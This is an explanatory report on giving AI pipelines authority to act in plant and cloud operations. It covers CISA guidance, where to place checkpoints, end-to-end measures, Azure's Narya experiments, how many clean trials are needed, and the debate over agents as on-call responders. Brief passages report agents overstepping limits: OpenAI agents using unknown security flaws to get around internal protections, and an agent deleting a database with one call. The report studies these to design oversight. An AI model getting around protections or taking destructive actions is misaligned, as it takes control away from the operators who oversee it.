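In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and seven partner agencies issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance on using AI in systems that monitor and control physical equipment. It advises that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

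This is a strong recommendation in voluntary guidance, not a ban. It clearly covers a language model that decides whether to trip the compressor, but it is less clear whether it covers a small model that classifies vibration. CISA also mentions controllers that run simple predictive models to help maintain a known safe state, and its broad definition of AI includes some conventional safety instrumented systems.

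The guidance states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," meaning protection from physical harm. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The NSA (2025) also lists human involvement in critical decisions among the guidance's key measures.

The guidance does not measure how well human oversight works, and the experiments on approval give reason for doubt. More usefully, it makes specific recommendations that operators learn to check an AI system's output against other sensors and their own senses, and that they compare the system's false positives with the base rate of real faults. CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving that system lasting access to the network. A diagnosis model connected this way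 could recommend a shutdown but not order one.

CISA wants any process that uses AI to be able to "revert to traditional automation or manual" control, and wants operators to set performance limits below which this happens. It also asks them to add the AI's failure modes to their existing safety and incident procedures, and warns that relying on AI can erode the skills that manual control requires.

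### Where to put the checkpoints

If the checks err independently, their order affects the amount of work and the delay, but not which cases pass all of them. Suppose V2 already feeds the pipeline, so software can compare it with V1 as soon as an alarm sounds. Only about 590 of the 10,094 alarms in the earlier example would then reach the diagnosis model. If the comparison came after diagnosis, the model would have to diagnose all 10,094.

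An early check also catches an error before later stages build on it. But agents in Singh and Pawar's experiment often ignored the first check's correction, so the check on V2 should hold the case back, not just attach a warning to it.

For a pipeline that can do serious damage, a reasonable order of priority is:

| Priority | Checkpoint | Where it goes | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate safety system, and credentials that can't perform irreversible steps | Outside the pipeline, before it goes live | Engineering practice and incidents |
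| 2 | Independent measurement | Between detection and diagnosis | One experiment on text, the 1979 case and probability theory |
| 3 | Limited first action | As soon as a fault is likely enough to justify its cost | Engineering practice and the cost calculation |
| 4 | Fixed rules and caps | At the actuator, at the moment of action | Engineering practice, with little published testing |
| 5 | Waiting period | Before deletions and other irreversible steps that aren't urgent | Incidents |
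| 6 | Approval by one or two people | After the automatic checks, with direct access to the evidence | Experiments, many with poor results |

The separate safety system and restricted credentials come first because they still work when every judgement inside the pipeline is wrong. Rules and caps belong at the actuator because every command must pass through it and conditions can change after an earlier check. Human approval comes last because people's attention is limited and their approval has performed badly in tests, although they may know something that no sensor records.

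Human approval is the checkpoint with the most experimental evidence, much of it discouraging. Experiments on early checks and on undoing failed repairs support parts of the order of checkpoints, but they used financial reports and simulated cloud faults rather than working plants. The evidence for separate safety systems comes from long engineering practice, which gives plants good reason to keep them but can't show how well they will work alongside an AI pipeline.

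The order also changes when time is short. If a bearing could seize within seconds and injure someone, there is no time for diagnosis, a second opinion or a waiting period, so the separate trip has to act alone. Its designers must plan for independent evidence in advance by giving it several sensors on separate mounts.

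## How can a pipeline show that it deserves authority to act?

A better score at one stage can make the whole pipeline worse. Suppose the compressor detector catches 95 per cent of faults and raises an alarm on 1 per cent of healthy readings, and engineers replace it with one that catches 99 per cent and raises an alarm on 2 per cent. With the same diagnosis model and careful supervisor, the pipeline would save about four more compressors over the million checks, worth about $7 million, but it would also carry out about 200 more false shutdowns, costing $40 million. Testing each stage separately also misses the handoffs and delays between them, so a plant has to measure the whole pipeline before letting it act.

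### End-to-end measures

The table applies five measures to two versions of the compressor pipeline. In one, the careful supervisor approves each stop. In the other, a five-minute check of sensor V2 at reduced load replaces the approval.

| Measure | Careful supervisor | Reading V2 |
|---|---|---|
| False shutdowns per year, 100 machines | 175 | 44 |
| Missed shutdowns per real fault | 12% | 23% |
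| Time from alarm to stop | About 2.5 minutes | More than 5 minutes |
| Harm caused by unneeded responses, per year | $35 million | $14 million |
| Share of alarms passed to people | 11%, to approve | 11%, to read a sensor |

The two versions lose almost the same amount in total, but through different errors. A plant where a seizing compressor could injure someone would probably prefer the supervisor, which misses about half as many faults. The last measure matters because a pipeline can improve its other figures by handing every hard case to a person.

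Azure uses a single figure that covers both kinds of error. Its customers rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one. The annual interruption rate, which *Annual Interruption Rate as a KPI, its measurement and comparison* (2019) describes, is the number of interruptions that 100 virtual machines would suffer in a year:

AIR = interruptions / machine-days × 365 × 100

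The interruption rate includes interruptions caused by unnecessary restarts as well as by failing disks, so a pipeline that intervenes too readily makes it worse. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) explains that Azure prefers this rate to the share of time a machine is available, partly because frequent short interruptions can annoy customers more than one long one.

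### The ladder of tests

Zhao and colleagues order tests in steps from recorded data to live action, with each step adding realism and risk. They argue that claims about a system should not go beyond what its most advanced test so far can support.

| Test | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Which method is more accurate on the same cases | How the pipeline investigates or acts |
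| Replay of past incidents | Accuracy on incidents that really happened | What would have followed a different action |
| Sandbox with injected faults | Whether actions and rollbacks work | How well they work on natural faults |
| Shadow mode | False proposals and delays in live conditions | The effects of the proposed actions |
| Limited live action | The effects of small, reversible actions | Effects that appear only at full scale |

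Replay is a particularly weak test of agents because they can request data that nobody recorded. If a new agent requests a bearing temperature that isn't in the recording, the team has to count the case as a failure, leave it out or invent a reading.

A sandbox can run thousands of faults in a weekend, but these faults may be easier to repair than real ones. Some of the faults in the STRATUS tests, for example, disappeared when the affected program restarted.

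In shadow mode, the pipeline receives live data but people still make the decisions. If it proposes stopping a compressor and the supervisor keeps the machine running, operators soon find out whether the proposal was wrong. If the supervisor stops the machine, someone has to open it and inspect the bearing to find out.

A short trial reveals false proposals much sooner than missed faults. Over two weeks, the pipeline would make about 34 false proposals across the company's 100 compressors, but only three or four real faults would occur. If there were three, a pipeline that misses one fault in ten would still have a 73 per cent chance of catching them all.

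Tests on a live system need strict limits. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) describes ChAP, a system that deliberately causes small faults in Netflix's live service. It runs only on weekdays between 9 am and 5 pm, and stops an experiment early if customers suffer too much. All the experiments running at once can affect at most 5 per cent of traffic in any region, and none may run while Netflix is moving traffic away from a region in trouble. Testing a shutdown pipeline under similar limits would cause little harm, but it would not show how the pipeline behaves at night or during another emergency. It also might not reveal the effects of a larger shutdown, since stopping one server in ten may be harmless even if stopping four would overload the rest.

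### What the 22-system audit found

Zhao and colleagues classified 22 language-model systems for cloud operations by the strongest thing each did when its developers tested it.

| Authority exercised in tests | Systems |
|---|---|
| Gives advice | 14 |
| Investigates, without being able to change anything | 6 |
| Carries out actions that a person approves one by one | 0 |
| Acts by itself within fixed limits | 2 |

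The empty row describes the arrangement in the compressor example, which people often propose as a safe compromise. None of the audited systems provides evidence of how well this arrangement works.

STRATUS and Nissist are the two systems that act by themselves. Nissist follows written troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps its software supports and leaves the others to an engineer. It was evaluated in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS has been tested only in testbeds. Neither has undergone a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and side effects, which Zhao and colleagues consider the strongest evidence.

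Twelve of the 22 systems have evidence from deployment or a user study, but most of it concerns advice or investigation. Such evidence can show that engineers use a system without showing that incidents end sooner.

The audit covers research papers found by August 2026, so companies may be running systems with more authority than these. Malik's Azure system, which is not among the 22, acts in production, but his account includes no incident counts.

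### How Narya measured its own effect

In the work they reviewed, Zhao and colleagues found controlled evidence from production for only one system, Narya. It predicts when a physical machine at Azure is about to fail and tries to protect the virtual machines on it. Narya is older than the language-model systems and uses written rules and a conventional machine-learning model.

Narya can choose only from a short list of responses. It can do nothing, keep new customers off the machine, move the virtual machines elsewhere while they run, restart the host software while preserving customers' work, or send the machine for repair. Some responses combine several of these steps.

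Levy and colleagues compared the responses by assigning them to suspect machines at random and counting interruptions. A machine that raised the same warning twice during an experiment got the same response both times. Its underlying condition was probably much the same each time, so giving it different responses would have made the comparison groups dependent on each other. They started counting when Narya made its decision, so that the count included failures that happened while a slow response was getting started. They also counted interruptions on the machines that received the moved work.

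In nine experiments in March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware failures it targeted by an estimated 26 per cent, compared with the fixed policy it replaced. Choosing the best response every time would have reduced them by 35 per cent. Narya had been running for 15 months when the paper appeared, but the 26 per cent figure covers only March. In other months of 2020, the reduction was mostly between 20 and 40 per cent.

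Narya achieved this even though about one in five of its warnings was false and it missed roughly half of the failures. It could still reduce harm because moving a virtual machine usually causes only a brief pause. A pipeline that responded to the same warnings by switching machines off would have done much more damage.

The engineers also learned from the experiments that some of their expectations were wrong. In one group of machines that gave a disk-controller warning, 85 per cent failed within a week. The engineers expected restarting the host software to help, but all 51 machines on which Narya tried this failed the restart's preliminary checks, so none could complete it. For another type of warning, the old policy was to send every suspect machine for repair after a week. Returning the machines to service instead halved the related interruptions.

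Measurement was possible because Narya had few responses, used each many times, and could count the results in the same unit. An agent that writes a new repair for every incident has no repeated results to compare. Random assignment also has to be acceptable. A plant could randomly choose between two ways of reducing the compressor's load, but it could not leave half of its failing bearings running for comparison.

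Statistical methods can partly substitute for randomized experiments. *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) recommends responses for unhealthy cloud machines using double machine learning. This technique can estimate an action's effect from records of actions that weren't assigned at random, but only if the records include everything important that influenced the choice. For example, if supervisors stop a compressor when they hear grinding and nobody logs the noise, stopping it will seem to cause broken bearings.

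Microsoft has since built a larger system on Narya's methods and claims a further reduction in reboots of over 36 per cent (*Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*).

### How many clean trials does it take?

Serious errors should be rare, so a test may not contain any. Suppose a pipeline carries out a wrong shutdown with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance that *n* trials contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

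(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a pipeline therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 trials if one fails.

Each false alarm that the diagnosis model confirms is a trial of whether the pipeline will shut down a compressor unnecessarily, and the plant has about 2.4 of these a day across its 100 compressors. Each real fault is a trial of whether the pipeline will miss a necessary shutdown, and the plant has about one every four days.

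| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time, for false shutdowns | Time, for missed shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 months | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.4 years | 34 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 34 years | 340 years |

Azure can collect this evidence much faster, because Narya handled hundreds to thousands of requests a day, but a small test would still show little. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) gives Azure's interruption rate as about 10 per 36,500 machine-days, so 100 machine-days of testing would produce an average of 0.03 interruptions. Even if a faulty update made interruptions ten times as common, a test of that size would have about a 76 per cent chance of finding none.

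The trials must also be independent and resemble the cases the pipeline will handle. If one loose mount causes 50 alarms in an afternoon, they are closer to one trial than to 50. Testing on 3,000 injected faults puts an upper limit on the error rate only for injected faults. At 95 per cent confidence, a pipeline with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the test one time in 20.

### What a model update does to the evidence

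Error-free trials are evidence only for the version of the pipeline that was tested. If the plant replaces the diagnosis model, the new one may make different mistakes, so strictly the count of error-free trials restarts at zero. A plant that changes its model every six months would see about 440 confirmed false alarms between changes. Even if the pipeline handled them all correctly, the plant could show only that the error rate was below 0.7 per cent.

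Replay can recover some of the lost evidence. SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026) describes a system that records live investigations and replays them against new model versions. If the plant knows from inspections which of 3,000 past cases were real faults, it can test the new model on all of them in a day. The results are good evidence as long as the new model queries the same data as the old one and engineers haven't used those cases to improve it. Once engineers fix an error that a replay exposed, that case is no longer a fair test of the new version, so the plant should hold some cases back.

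The evidence can also become outdated when nobody changes the model. Levy and colleagues describe a warning about slow storage for which doing nothing seemed the best response in early 2020. In late March, moving the virtual machines became consistently better, and the engineers never found out why. They noticed the shift because Narya was still trying both responses. Another time, an update to other software changed the format of a few critical signals, and Narya stopped reading them properly until its monitoring caught the problem.

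Zhao and colleagues therefore want operators to treat authority as revocable. After a significant change to the model, its tools or the telemetry, the system would return to shadow mode until replays and limited live tests again supported letting it act. A small improvement in diagnosis may not be worth months without automatic action at a plant.

### Should agents be the first responders?

Software companies usually keep an engineer on call to handle alerts at any hour. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), the software engineer Boris Tane argues that agents should take over most of this work. He is building polylane, a product in this field, so he has a commercial interest in that argument.

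Tane argues that companies set high alert thresholds because people's attention is scarce, and therefore ignore weak signs of trouble. An agent can investigate every alert cheaply, so a company could run thousands of checks where it now runs fifty. The agent would close false alarms, repair what it could and call an engineer for the rest. For many repairs, it would write a code change for a person to accept or reject.

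More alarms also give the agent more chances to make mistakes. The compressor company gets about 24 alarms a day. If an agent responded wrongly to 1 in 1,000, it would make a mistake about every six weeks. With 100 times as many alarms and the same error rate, it would make more than two a day.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026). He expects agents to solve many incidents, but he worries about the complex incident that an agent tries and fails to solve. The agent's repairs make things worse, and people arrive late to a system that is now harder to understand than at the start. They may even have to fight agents that keep repeating failed repairs. He points out that a controller must be complex to handle many situations, and that this complexity makes its behaviour harder to predict.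 As an example, he cites OpenAI agents that used unknown security flaws to get around internal protections.

Hochstein offers a forecast but no data on how often this will happen, and Tane's essay doesn't present outcome data either. The AWS and Facebook outages support part of Hochstein's forecast, since automatic responses made both worse, although neither company attributed its outage to AI. The main disagreement is over whether an agent will recognise a problem it can't solve and call someone in time. Operators can test this in a sandbox by including faults the agent can't repair and counting how many repairs it attempts before it asks for help. They can also limit the damage by requiring the agent to stop and call a person after one failed repair.

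Tane suggests starting with a two-week trial in which an agent with read-only access posts its findings on one noisy alert before any engineer looks. Engineers then count how often they concluded anything the agent hadn't. This is a low-effort form of shadow mode, but an engineer who has read the agent's answer may just agree with it, and the count leaves out wrong claims that the engineer accepted. The trial would be better if engineers wrote down their own conclusions before reading the agent's.

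### Where companies withhold authority

Some companies that already use agents for incidents let them investigate but not act. The team behind Kiro, the Amazon coding agent involved in the December 2025 disruption, uses it to investigate alarms in its own service. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent posted a diagnosis that narrowed the cause to a software bug or a problem with adding capacity, and it recommended a next step. The engineer on call read the evidence and decided what to do.

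The vendor reports that its agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts and that 96.9 per cent of the agent's tool calls only read information. The percentage doesn't account for the consequences of each call. About 31 in every 1,000 calls do something other than read, and the PocketOS agent deleted a database with one call. Read-only access is therefore a stronger safeguard than a high share of calls that only read.

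LegalZoom, an online legal services company, also makes its incident agent read-only by default when it works unsupervised. The company excluded changes from the incident process because it couldn't be sure that an approval request would reach someone at the right moment. The agent had also once opened four code changes for a single outage, which reviewers would have had to sort out during an emergency.

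An agent that can't change anything may still have the power to decide whether to wake someone. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company's model checks alerts against written criteria and decides whether each can wait until morning. At the plant, an agent with the same job could cause a missed shutdown by closing an alarm about a failing bearing. To show that the agent wrongly closes alarms in fewer than 1 in 100 real faults, the plant would need about 300 faults without such an error, which would take more than three years.
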